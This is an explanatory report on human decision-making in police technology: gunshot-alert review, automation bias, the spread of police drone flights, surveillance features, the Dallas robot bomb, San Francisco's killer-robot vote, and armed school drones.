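If a pilot sent a drone to 100 alerts at New York's rate for June 2023, police would confirm 13 shootings, rule out five and never settle the other 82. The pilot would have about a one in four chance of seeing no confirmed shooting in the first ten flights (0.87 to the tenth power). It would be natural to start treating the flights as routine and to look less carefully at the next street. The pilot would also have few chances to learn to distrust the alerts, since only about one in 20 flights ends with a definite false alarm.

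Armed officers responding to the same alert have different expectations. Chicago dispatchers gave these alerts the same priority as a gun crime in progress, and the police department warned officers that one or more offenders might still be there. That caution is sensible even if only one alert in ten leads officers to a shooting. But officers may hear that a reviewer has "confirmed" the gunfire, when the reviewer has judged only that a recording sounded like gunfire.

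The danger is greatest for people who happen to be outside. Chicago police stopped 1,740 people after 1,056 of the alerts, and recovered a gun in only 152 of those cases. The inspector general also found that some officers cited the number of past alerts in an area, including alerts police had never resolved, as a reason to stop or pat down someone there.

A drone that arrives before the officers can provide a better check on the alert. The pilot can tell the officers, for example, that a man is walking a dog and nobody is running or lying on the ground. But most shell casings are hard to see from 200 feet, and a shooter may have left before the drone arrived. The pilot should describe what the camera shows without declaring the alert real or false, because the officers may otherwise assume that two people have independently confirmed it.

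### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They asked students to fly a simulated aircraft and monitor its gauges. Some students had a computer aid that flagged problems and recommended what to do. The aid was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges were always right.

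Students who had an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, because they had stopped looking at the gauges that contradicted it.

Students in a simulator might care less about mistakes than professionals do, so Dror and colleagues tested 23 fingerprint examiners. Max cites their study in discussing how software influences forensic work. Examiners often start from a computer's ranked list of possible matches. The researchers put altered lists into the examiners' normal casework, moving the true match up or down but leaving the prints unchanged. The position of the match affected how often examiners missed it, and they made more false identifications near the top of the list.

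Newer AI tools produce the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on their diagnoses, compared with about 85% for doctors given error-free advice. All 44 had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output.

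None of these experiments tested gunshot reviewers or drone pilots. The reviewers' high rejection rate in Chicago suggests that automation bias is not their main problem. It is more likely to be a problem for pilots, who see only the alerts that reviewers approved and have little reason to expect a mistake.

### Four reasons people stop checking

Lack of time is the most obvious reason confirmation can become a formality. A SoundThinking reviewer has well under a minute to decide whether a possibly ambiguous sound was gunfire. Experts told the Associated Press that this pressure could lead reviewers to choose gunfire when in doubt. The company has a good reason to hurry, because a victim may be bleeding. A pilot who is free to recall the drone also has the length of the flight to reconsider the alert.

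More time would not help a pilot who has nothing to check the alert against. Police can play ShotSpotter's recording, but if the reviewer mistook a firework for gunfire, the pilot probably would too. A 911 call is more useful because the caller heard or saw the event independently. In Durham, police confirmed about 44% of the alerts with a 911 call and about 9% of those without one. Callers may also have helped police find the evidence, so the difference does not prove that the other alerts were wrong more often. Still, a pilot who knows that three people have called has a much better basis for a decision than one who has only the alert.

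People also stop checking when they rarely learn of their errors. A ShotSpotter reviewer who mistakes a firecracker for a gun will probably never hear about it, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. With one correction per 1,265 alerts, even a careless reviewer would receive little criticism. The pilot can see the street through the drone, but an empty street does not show whether the reviewer was wrong.

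Finally, wrongly dismissing an alert can do more harm than wrongly confirming one. A reviewer who dismisses a real shooting may leave someone to die, while a false alarm takes up about half an hour of some officers' time. New York's ShotSpotter contract adds a financial reason to approve, since the company owes the city a credit if it misses too many shootings but pays nothing for false alarms. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* repeated this criticism when it announced that the office was returning the renewal on procedural grounds. A pilot deciding whether to launch a drone faces much the same choice on a smaller scale.

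A department can easily fix one of these problems without fixing the others. For example, requiring the pilot to wait 30 seconds before launching would give the pilot more time but no new information.

### How a human check can protect a bad tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that most of them depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people cannot reliably do. The requirement then makes matters worse because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject as too unreliable, on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. If the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

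Green would instead require the agency to show that the algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the tool.

In 2013 a ShotSpotter witness testified that the company's reviewers worked with a system known to produce false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen." When its software is questioned, the company points to these reviewers, but it has not published their error rate. By 2023 its employees had testified as expert witnesses in 250 court cases. Under Green's approach, a city would have asked for the reviewers' test results before signing the contract.

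But Green's argument does not show that cities would be better off without reviewers. If reviewers do remove 94% of the sounds, without them Chicago police would have received about 16 times as many alerts, most of them probably worthless. Human review can be valuable even if it is too weak to justify everything police and prosecutors use confirmed alerts for.

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing blame. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely practiced. They made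 serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them badly prepared to take over.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, applies Elish's idea to drone swarms in disaster response and warns that blame will tend to fall on the operator closest to the system unless organizations explicitly assign responsibility beforehand.

A police drone pilot could easily end up in that position. Suppose a pilot approves a launch to a false alert and reports a man holding something dark, and an officer then shoots the man. Investigators would find the pilot's name in the launch record and the pilot's voice on the radio recording. They would find it harder to trace the reviewer's decision, the contract that penalized only missed shootings, or the department's choice to give one pilot three drones. The pilot would still deserve some blame if the description was careless, but most of the conditions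 that made the mistake likely were outside the pilot's control.

Elish's account is about operators. It leaves out people like Michael Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail although he had no part in running the system.

### When review does catch errors

People can catch a machine's errors in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline where software gave each report a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also compare the score with what callers had told them.

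Accountability can help as well. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer automation-related errors than people who did not expect to justify themselves. Making people accountable for other goals did not have the same benefit. A department that judges its pilots by how fast they launch should therefore not expect them to check alerts more carefully as a result.

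Reviewers also need regular practice at finding errors. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and learn at once whether they missed one. SoundThinking could do the same with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks. Reviewers would then get the feedback that police almost never provide, and cities could see how often reviewers are wrong.

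Reviewers can also judge the evidence before seeing the software's answer. If they see the label "firecracker" before hearing a recording, they may listen for a firecracker instead of forming their own judgment to compare with the label. Judging the recording first would take a few more seconds, but the software could show its label as soon as the reviewer entered an answer.

Drone pilots have one advantage over the reviewers, because the flight gives them new information. To use it, they need to know whether anyone has called 911, have time to watch the video, and be free to turn the drone around without having to defend the decision each time. The reviewers would also benefit if the department told SoundThinking what its drones and officers found, including the many times they found nothing.

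## How drone flights spread from emergencies to routine calls

Even a genuine alert may not warrant a drone. When a department had one launch site and a pilot stationed on a roof, a flight to a minor complaint used scarce staff time and could leave no drone for the next emergency. With docks across the city and a pilot already at a desk, an extra flight takes only about 15 minutes of the pilot's attention. A person still decides whether to launch, but can easily start asking whether a drone is free instead of whether the call needs one.

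Flights have multiplied in San Francisco and Los Angeles, while Chula Vista seems to have cut back.

### The calls Chula Vista's drones answered

Chula Vista's drone plan included routine calls from early on. In its 2020 award entry, the Chula Vista Police Department said that well-being checks, disturbances and psychological evaluations were three of the city's five most frequent types of call. It presented the drones as a way to give officers better information on those calls.

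Drones went to about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, according to Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, an analysis of the department's public data. The 2023 figure was 5% of all calls for service. Disturbances involving a person accounted for nearly 12% of drone dispatches, mental health evaluations for 6% and domestic violence for 5%. Disturbances made up 27%, domestic violence 14% and traffic collisions 12% in an earlier count of the first three years, published in Western City, a magazine for California city officials.

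The three most common types of call fell from 53% of drone responses to 23%. The department may have sent drones to many more kinds of call, or it may have started using more specific labels.

The labels also don't show how serious a call was. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024), summarizing a WIRED magazine investigation, reports that the calls ranged from noise complaints to homicides. Some calls are more serious than they look, and Sergeant Anthony Molina told Government Technology that "unknown problem" can mean a caller who screams and says nothing else.

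Arrest figures are even harder to interpret. The department says its drones assisted in 3,038 arrests on more than 20,000 calls, or about 15%. CBS 8, a San Diego television station, examined 8,883 flights since January 2022 and found only 21 that resulted in an arrest or citation. At the department's rate, that many flights would have assisted in about 1,350 arrests. The figures probably differ because the department counts arrests at calls a drone attended, while the station counted the result recorded for the flight.

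Molina also said the department had begun sending drones to fewer calls because of privacy concerns. Mission totals from the City of Chula Vista support this. The program took 28 months to go from 10,000 missions to 20,000, or about 360 a month. The next 5,000 took nearly two years, or very roughly 230 a month. Money may also have been a factor, but the decline shows that the number of flights does not have to keep rising just because they are cheap.

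### Growth in San Francisco and Los Angeles

San Francisco police promise on their *San Francisco PD Flight Dashboard* to use drones "to reactively respond to emergency calls" and not to look for wrongdoing. The department started with six drones in May 2024 and now has 98. Melendez and Myers analyzed its flight logs for the television station ABC7 in *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (2026). They found dozens of flights a month in mid-2024, more than 100 by spring 2025 and more than 600 in February 2026. Some of the growth came from training, including 274 flights in January.

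Stolen vehicles prompted the most flights, followed by robbery, burglary, reports of a person with a gun, and auto burglary. Many of these crimes are not emergencies in the sense of a life in danger. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), a University of California, Berkeley, review for the city's police oversight board, reports that property crime accounted for 78% of San Francisco's drone missions.

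The flights were concentrated in the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin. Maftah describes the areas with the most flights as having some of the city's largest minority and low-income populations, and warns of unequal treatment. That is a real concern, but a map of flights can't show whether treatment is unequal, because these areas may also produce more robbery reports. A fair comparison would use the share of similar robbery calls that get a drone in each neighborhood.

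Even the total number of flights is uncertain. WIRED reported more than 1,400 launches through March 2026, but that figure is probably out of date because it closely matches a newspaper count from October 2025. A copy of the city's log in AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA* contains 7,481 flights through June 2026, with a median length of 14 minutes.

Los Angeles police flew drones 3,030 times to support calls from June through December 2025, according to The LA Local's *LAPD is using drones more than ever to watch crowds during protests* (2026). They passed that total in the first four months of 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 430 to more than 750. Officials estimated that drones arriving first could handle about 10% of all calls.

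### The evidence on benefits

Drones arrive sooner than patrol cars. On Chula Vista's most urgent calls in 2024, drones took about 3.5 minutes on average and patrol cars nearly eight, according to Government Technology's analysis. For 911 calls overall, Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives four to five minutes for drones and six to nine for officers. These comparisons favor the drones, because the pilot can launch while the caller is still talking and can choose calls within easy reach. A victim who needs someone to stop an assault also still has to wait for the patrol car.

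Drones can also make it unnecessary to send a patrol car. In Schenectady, New York, drones arrived first on 868 of 1,529 flights, and 497 calls never required a ground unit, according to *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), a report by the drone manufacturer BRINC. That is about a third of the flights, compared with roughly a quarter in Chula Vista and Pearland. However, BRINC does not compare these calls with similar ones that had no drone.

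This measure becomes less reliable as flights spread to minor calls. If a drone checks a complaint that no officer would have reached anyway, the department can count the call as closed without an officer, even though the flight saved no patrol time. Molina said that Chula Vista's drone officers sometimes phone the caller to decide whether to clear a call. In those cases, the phone conversation may have been as useful as the drone flight. Still, callers benefit from getting some kind of answer to a complaint that would otherwise have sat in a queue all evening.

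Evidence that video calms a response consists mostly of single cases, of which the taco-shop lighter is the best known. Maftah looked for data and rated the claim "anecdotal only", but accepted that drones arrive three to five minutes faster. Drones have also helped in cases with no confrontation. Las Vegas police reported finding a missing child with a thermal camera, according to Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*.

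The boldest claims are about crime. Skydio writes that San Francisco's drones and investigation center "helped deliver" a 30% fall in crime in 2025. Crime also fell in many other cities that year, so the figure is weak evidence that the drones helped.

Maftah's own test suggests the opposite but is no stronger. It compares changes in crime clearance between three categories with many drone flights and four with few. From 2024 to 2025, the average rise was 10% in the first group and 67% in the second. Arson clearance rose 199%, and without it the second group's average is 23%. Maftah also compares these changes with the previous year's, which makes the drone group look 115 points worse. Leaving assault out of the drone group and arson out of the other reverses that result. Maftah acknowledges that the comparison is descriptive and cannot show what the drones caused.

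More independent work has begun. Scott Mourtgos, a University of South Carolina criminologist and former police officer, studied the drone program in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026. He found that drones often arrived before the department had dispatched a patrol car and resolved a meaningful share of calls without one.

*Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) registers a study in San Francisco with a control district. The study will compare calls that get a drone with other calls in the same district and with similar calls in the control district. The control district matters because pilots choose the calls where they expect a drone to help, and those calls might have gone well without one. The fairest test would compare all eligible calls in the two districts, whether or not a drone flew.

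### What decides where the camera looks

Software can do some of the watching once a drone is in the air. The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026) reports that Skydio advertises that its drones can read a license plate from 800 feet. In a 2025 demonstration, the company's chief executive showed how two officers could together operate eight drones while the software tracked plates and automatically followed people.

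To start automatic following, the pilot typically selects a person or car on the screen. After that one decision, the software finds the target in each new frame and moves the camera or the drone to keep it in view until someone decides to stop. When each pilot has four drones, the following may continue for some time after the reason for it has ended.

A drone pilot can choose to zoom in on one suspicious car and read its plate, while a license plate reader (LPR) records the plates that pass through the picture, along with details such as make and color. Rahul Sidhu, a Flock Safety executive, told potential customers that the company's drones "are flying LPR cameras as well," according to EFF. Not every Flock drone has the feature switched on, though police in Redondo Beach, California, planned to activate it. EFF warns that some cities may buy a drone without realizing it includes a plate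 reader.

Person detection marks human figures in the video. It can help a pilot find a lost hiker, and anyone with a recording can also run it after the drone has landed and decide then what to look for.

| Function | Human decision | What can then run by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming in on one plate | Pilot points the camera | Nothing more |
| Continuous plate reading | Department switches it on | Logging of passing cars |
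| Automatic following | Pilot selects a target | Keeping the target in view |
| Person detection | Pilot or analyst runs it, live or later | Marking people in the video |

Continuous license plate reading leaves the pilot with the least control. An administrator may have turned it on months earlier, and a pilot searching for a missing child has no reason to think about the cars below. Deciding which calls get a drone then matters more, because every flight to a minor complaint can also add to a record of where people drive.

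### Twenty flights over San Francisco

Departments usually release videos that make their drones look useful. In June 2026, security researchers Sam Curry and Maik Robert found live video from five San Francisco police drones on the open internet. Someone with access to the department's Skydio software had created a sharing link with no access code and a one-year expiry date. The researchers saved about 48 hours of flights and gave them to WIRED. The police said the link was restricted and internal, and that outsiders had improperly accessed it.

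The archive contains more than three hours of color video from 20 flights. WIRED's reporters ran object-detection software on the footage and found hundreds of people and vehicles, with clear views of dozens of faces. One frame of a downtown intersection contained 34 people. The sample is small and comes from one city, but the police did not select it.

Some flights closely match what departments promise. Four drones followed a man suspected of stealing from a vehicle, and officers caught him as he hid behind a parked car. Other flights are harder to justify. A drone sent to a "prowler" call zoomed in on a young person sitting on a roof with headphones on, then left. Another, sent to a "person with a gun" call, focused on a man who was stooped on a sidewalk and seemed drunk.

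Jay Stanley of the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, watched all the videos and thought many flights accomplished nothing. Sometimes officers were already at the scene when the drone arrived, and it hovered and flew back. He acknowledged that finding an empty scene can be useful if it saves officers a trip. As with gunshot alerts, a flight that finds nothing is not necessarily a mistake.

Stanley reviewed a drone flight that followed two young men, one of whom police records described as suspicious. As their car wandered around the city and waited in a driveway, he began to find their movements suspicious too. Then they parked, took a basketball out of the trunk and went to play. A pilot who starts with the same description is likely to interpret the movements the same way, and has less time than Stanley did to reconsider.

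San Francisco's policy tells pilots to keep the camera on areas necessary to the mission and away from places where people expect privacy. The city's drone feeds ran from take-off to landing and included apartments, rooftops and courtyards. DroneXL, which supports police drones, said this was in direct tension with the policy and praised Montgomery County for pointing its cameras at the horizon on the way to a call. Stanley doubts that pointing cameras at the horizon protects privacy, given how many apartment windows the San Francisco cameras caught. Both may be right, since a camera aimed at the horizon captures mostly sky and distant roofs over suburban houses but points straight into a high-rise.

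The LAPD tells its drone pilots to start recording only when the drone reaches the location or person of interest, according to the department's program page. This limits what the department can search later, but the pilot and any officer with access to the live feed can still watch on the way.

### Crowds, patrols and private cameras

San Francisco police began using drones to watch crowds early in their drone program. Gazetteer SF's *SFPD quietly deployed drones at Outside Lands* (2024) matched flight records to the dates and places of the Pride celebrations, a music festival and a skateboarding event. The police had logged the flights as a "command authorized special event" without giving a specific safety reason.

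The department has since dropped that label. In September 2025 it replaced free-text reasons with four categories to make the data more consistent, according to the note on SFPD's *San Francisco Police Department Drone Flight Logs*: criminal investigation, training or test, major or critical incident, and fire or mutual aid. AH Datalytics displays 50 flights from late February through June 2026, of which 45 are labeled criminal investigations. Those 45 include searches for missing people, a well-being check, a traffic stop and an 18-minute flight to a protest. The category column now gives very little information about why a drone flew, though a separate description still identifies the protest.

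Los Angeles police launched drones at least 31 times over a January 2026 protest against immigration raids and 32 times over a March protest against the Trump administration. The Intercept found that nine of the March flights began before officers ordered the crowd to disperse. Lieutenant Matthew Jacobs said commanders nearly always request a drone because of a crime in progress, but the department sometimes just "wants to see how big a crowd is." He also said the department does not record unless a crime is occurring.

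The Los Angeles department promises that its drones do not patrol and only answer calls from the public or requests from officers at a scene. A commander at a protest is an officer at a scene, so protest flights fit the promise, but they don't resemble the emergencies used to introduce the program. Flights over crowds can still help people. DRONELIFE reported that one of the Texas state police's flights over protests in 2025 helped find a person with heat stroke.

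Patrol is a larger change, because nobody has reported anything before the drone takes off. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office's *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026) argues that a pilot responding to a reported crime knows where to go, what to look for and when to leave. On patrol, the office says, the pilot watches people first and then decides whether anyone deserves investigation. The office opposes the policy, but it describes the pilot's task well. It also lists five California departments, including Chula Vista's, that rule out patrol or general surveillance by drone.

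According to the office, San Francisco police reported about 1,122 deployments in 2025, including some patrols, although patrol was not among the uses the city approved in 2024. A draft order in 2026 would have allowed drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed." After objections, the police commission approved an amended version five to one in October. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reports in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy* that the amended order bars "general surveillance" but permits flights for "public safety." A pilot could classify most flights as "public safety." The order still needed approval from the city's Board of Supervisors.

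Private cameras could also give police more reasons to fly drones. Axon's Fusus system lets police view public and private cameras together, according to EFF. An operator who notices something odd on a shop's camera could send a drone without a 911 call.

### Deliberate expansion or drift

Police leaders may have decided to use drones more widely. San Francisco's draft order is the clearest evidence, because drafting an order is a deliberate act. Lieutenant Scott Ryan told Melendez and Myers that the department was "absolutely" using its drones to send a message to people who come to the city to commit crimes.

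The other explanation is drift. Nobody decides to lower the standard, but each pilot has an idle drone that launches quickly and faces no penalty for a needless flight. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told Gazetteer SF that departments with new toys "tend to invent reasons to use them." Events in San Francisco partly support this account, because written permission came after the patrol flights had begun. The department reported patrol flights for 2025. In mid-2026 the supervisors approved continued use as described in that report, and in October the commission voted on the broader order. But a commander could have ordered the patrols in an unpublished memo, in which case the expansion was deliberate from the start.

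The growth in flights cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a department with 16 times as many drones would fly more even if its pilots applied the same standard. A better measure is the share of each type of call that gets a drone. If the share for vandalism jumps in the week after a new order, someone probably decided to send drones to those calls. If it rises gradually wherever the department installs a dock, with no change in the rules, drift is more likely. Dated copies of internal orders, training material and software settings would show whether the rules or the practice changed first.

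Time of day could also help show whether pilots drifted into flying to minor calls or followed a deliberate policy. Drift should produce these flights mainly in quiet hours, when the drones would otherwise sit in their docks, while under a policy more of them should continue when the city is busy. San Francisco's public log can't be used to check this because it gives the date of each flight but not the time, according to AH Datalytics' *About the data*. The department could check internally, since the leaked files show that its drones record their position every second from take-off to landing.

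## Who decides when a police robot uses force

As of late 2026, a person had given the order in the known American cases where a police robot injured or killed someone, although software now does much of the flying in drone programs and some of the launching. The person deciding is no longer always a police officer. In Dallas in 2016, the police chief decided to use force after hours of negotiation. In nine schools due to get drones armed with pepper gel, a private company's staff in another state would decide, and they might have ten seconds to do it.

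### The bomb in Dallas

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police at a protest in downtown Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine more officers and two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Police trapped him on the second floor of a community college and negotiated with him by phone for several hours.

Johnson was behind a brick wall, and police chief David Brown decided that trying to arrest or shoot him would be too dangerous, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). Brown asked his officers for another plan. He later said they improvised one in 15 or 20 minutes, and his main guidance was not to bring the building down.

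Dallas police attached a pound of C4, a military explosive, to a remote-controlled robot of the kind bomb squads use to keep people away from explosives. *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb* (Silverman, 2016), based on the journalist's records request, identifies the robot as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1. Officers drove it close to Johnson and set off the charge, which killed him. No US police department had done this before, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018).

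Brown said the decision to use force was his, and he had the information, time and authority to refuse. The robot made no decisions. The police used it to kill Johnson without putting an officer in his line of fire.

That distance changes the justification for killing. An officer who shoots someone usually says that the person was about to kill the officer or somebody else. Nobody has to protect a robot, so the case for the bomb rested on the danger Johnson still posed to people. Brown said that negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the threat, and Johnson had claimed to have planted bombs downtown. But the police had him cornered and might have waited longer or used the robot to deliver tear gas. KUT's *Dallas officers who killed July 7 gunman face no charges* reports that the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, so outsiders can't judge this well.

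Prosecutors reviewed the killing as they would a shooting. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that all police shootings in Dallas go to a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges. In January 2018, almost 19 months after the attack, the district attorney announced that the grand jury had returned a "no bill," meaning no charges. KERA News (2018) quotes Brown as saying, "This wasn't an ethical dilemma for me." The grand jury had to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, but not who should be allowed to order such a killing next time or what they should have to try first.

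### One week in San Francisco

San Francisco took up those questions in 2022 because a new California law, AB 481, required police to get public approval for military-style equipment, including robots. One supervisor proposed a sentence barring robots from using force against anyone, but the police department replaced it with one that allowed robots to kill.

Under the draft quoted by the California Globe, police could use robots in training, arrests, emergencies and searches under a warrant, and to inspect suspicious devices. They could use one to kill only when the risk to the lives of the public or officers was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available." Before the vote, supervisors added that officers must first try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work. Only a few high-ranking officers could give the order. The department said it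 had no plans to put guns on robots but might send one with an explosive charge, as Dallas police had.

On November 29, the supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), police chief William Scott called deadly robots "a last resort option" for a time of "unthinkable mass violence." If a gunman is shooting from a room that officers cannot enter without being killed, a robot might save both the officers and the people he is shooting at.

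Opponents argued that robots would make killing easier by putting officers at a distance. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* points out that the city's police were 9.7 times more likely to kill Black people than white people between 2013 and 2021, and warns that robots would worsen this disparity. In his press release *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, Supervisor Dean Preston, who voted no, said the city should be reducing police officers' use of force instead of "giving them new tools to kill people."

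A week later the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to ban robots from using deadly force for now and sending the question back to a committee that could revive the proposal, Fortune's *San Francisco bans killer robots week after authorizing deadly force* (2022) reports. Supervisor Gordon Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Matthew Guariglia of EFF credited public outcry and local organizing for the reversal in San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now*.

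The proposal required more human deliberation than an ordinary police shooting, since an officer with a pistol doesn't need a commander's permission to fire. Headlines about "killer robots" wrongly suggested that machines would choose whom to kill. The opponents' better argument was that a senior officer who can kill without risking anyone on their own side may be too willing to do it. The one death in Dallas is too little evidence to confirm or refute that argument.

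### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it would develop a Taser-armed drone meant to stop people without killing them. Chief executive Rick Smith made the announcement shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. In Smith's concept video, the drones wait in school ceilings, in cases that resemble smoke detectors, until a trained pilot flies them by remote control (Barrett, 2022).

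A person would decide when the Taser drone fired, but its launch might have been automatic. In his book *The End of Killing*, Smith imagined a drone that takes off when an AI-enabled microphone detects gunfire, according to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*.

Smith argued that a remotely operated, non-lethal drone would be "far safer than sending an armed human being into a volatile setting," Police Magazine reports. But a few weeks earlier, after the company's AI ethics board had studied Taser drones for more than a year, most of its members had advised Axon against running even a pilot study, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The board had never considered the drones as a response to mass shootings.

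Nine of the 12 members resigned. In their *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they objected to the drones and to the plan to surround possible targets with cameras that could stream live video. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, raised the more practical objection that drones can't open doors (SiliconANGLE, 2022). The resigning members said they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner" (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

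Smith said Axon was "pausing work on this project," which left the company free to resume it. In 2023 Axon bought a maker of military drones, but it does not seem to have released a Taser drone.

### Pepper gel in the school hallway

Another company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, has since put a similar idea into schools with a service it sells called Campus Guardian Angel. Its drones are about the size of a pizza and sit in boxes near the ceiling. They can sound sirens, flash strobe lights, spray pepper gel and ram a person at about 60 miles an hour.

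The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reported that at least nine schools were due to get the drones: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. The Florida legislature paid $557,000 for the first year and approved another $564,000 for the second. The drones' supplier has held about half of its 25 demonstrations in Texas, but neither of the Texas districts named in The Texas Tribune's *Photos* had committed to buying the service by March 2026.

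Deltona High School, north of Orlando, was the first to install the drones. It has 13 boxes with three drones each, in places such as the cafeteria and the gym. The company chose a few locations rather than trying to protect the whole school, according to WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*.

A teacher or administrator first raises the alarm with a button or an app, and a team on duty around the clock in Austin receives it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the company's protocols require the operators to activate the drones rather than letting the alarm launch them automatically. Staff can investigate the alarm while the drones are taking off, much as police can launch a drone before a reviewer has confirmed a gunshot.

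Each team has 11 members, four of them pilots, according to Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters*. A commander directs the pilots toward the attacker, one person tracks the threat, another selects camera views for the police, and others talk to teachers, students and parents. Some of the pilots are champion drone racers. Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL who planned hostage rescues and drone strikes, leads the tactical side.

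The pilots are supposed to increase force in steps. *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025) reports that the drone first sounds a siren and the team orders the person to drop the gun and lie down. If the person refuses, the pilot uses pepper spray, and if that fails, the pilot can ram the person with the drone. King said in ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026) that the team would have to "escalate a lot faster" against someone already shooting into classrooms.

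The human in the loop for every use of force is therefore an employee of the vendor. Gunshot-detection vendors also have their own employees confirm alerts, but the drone vendor's employees can injure people directly. Deltona's school deputy expects the drones to show him where the attacker is and to distract the attacker if he has to fight. In the public descriptions, he has no stated power to approve the pepper gel or call off a ramming, and it is unclear whether the commander must authorize a ramming or the pilot may decide alone.

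This may still be better than having nobody there. Police typically take several minutes to arrive, and Justin Marston, the chief executive, told Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) that most mass shootings are over in two minutes. A pilot who is in no danger can also take another second to look before acting, which a frightened officer in the same hallway may not be able to do.

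### What the pilot has to get right

The company aims to respond within five seconds of an alarm, reach the attacker within 15, and stop or weaken the attacker within 60. The first two targets leave about ten seconds to fly through the building and find the right person. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described the 15 seconds as an aim.

Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told the Inquirer he feared pilots might hit a fleeing student, or mistake a police officer for the attacker after a false alarm. Officers also run through a school with guns drawn, and some arrive in plain clothes. In *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026), another consultant, Michael Dorn, points out that several teachers may press their buttons at once, which makes it harder to tell where the attacker is.

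Most alarms will probably be false. The Inquirer cites a Washington Post count of 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so at that rate the average school would have one shooting about every 6,000 years. Even at a school with ten times the average risk, nearly every alarm will be a drill, a mistake or something less serious than a shooting. The pilots can use their cameras to check before they spray anyone, but they will be checking while they think children may be dying.

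Software may add to that pressure. Volusia County's schools, which include Deltona, use AI to detect guns on camera, and King said the software gives his team a location and "a picture of the guy." The picture could help the pilots avoid hitting the wrong person, but it could also lead them to someone who has no gun. In October 2025, an AI system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty bag of chips as a possible firearm, and in January 2025 another failed to detect a gun before a fatal shooting in Nashville, according to Von Quednow in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*.

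A mistake could do serious harm. The drones weigh four to six pounds and, at 60 miles an hour, have five to eight times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90 miles an hour. Marston compares the impact to a blow from a baseball bat, which can kill someone if it hits the head. The company intends the drones to be "non-lethal," but a strike to the head might still kill a 14-year-old.

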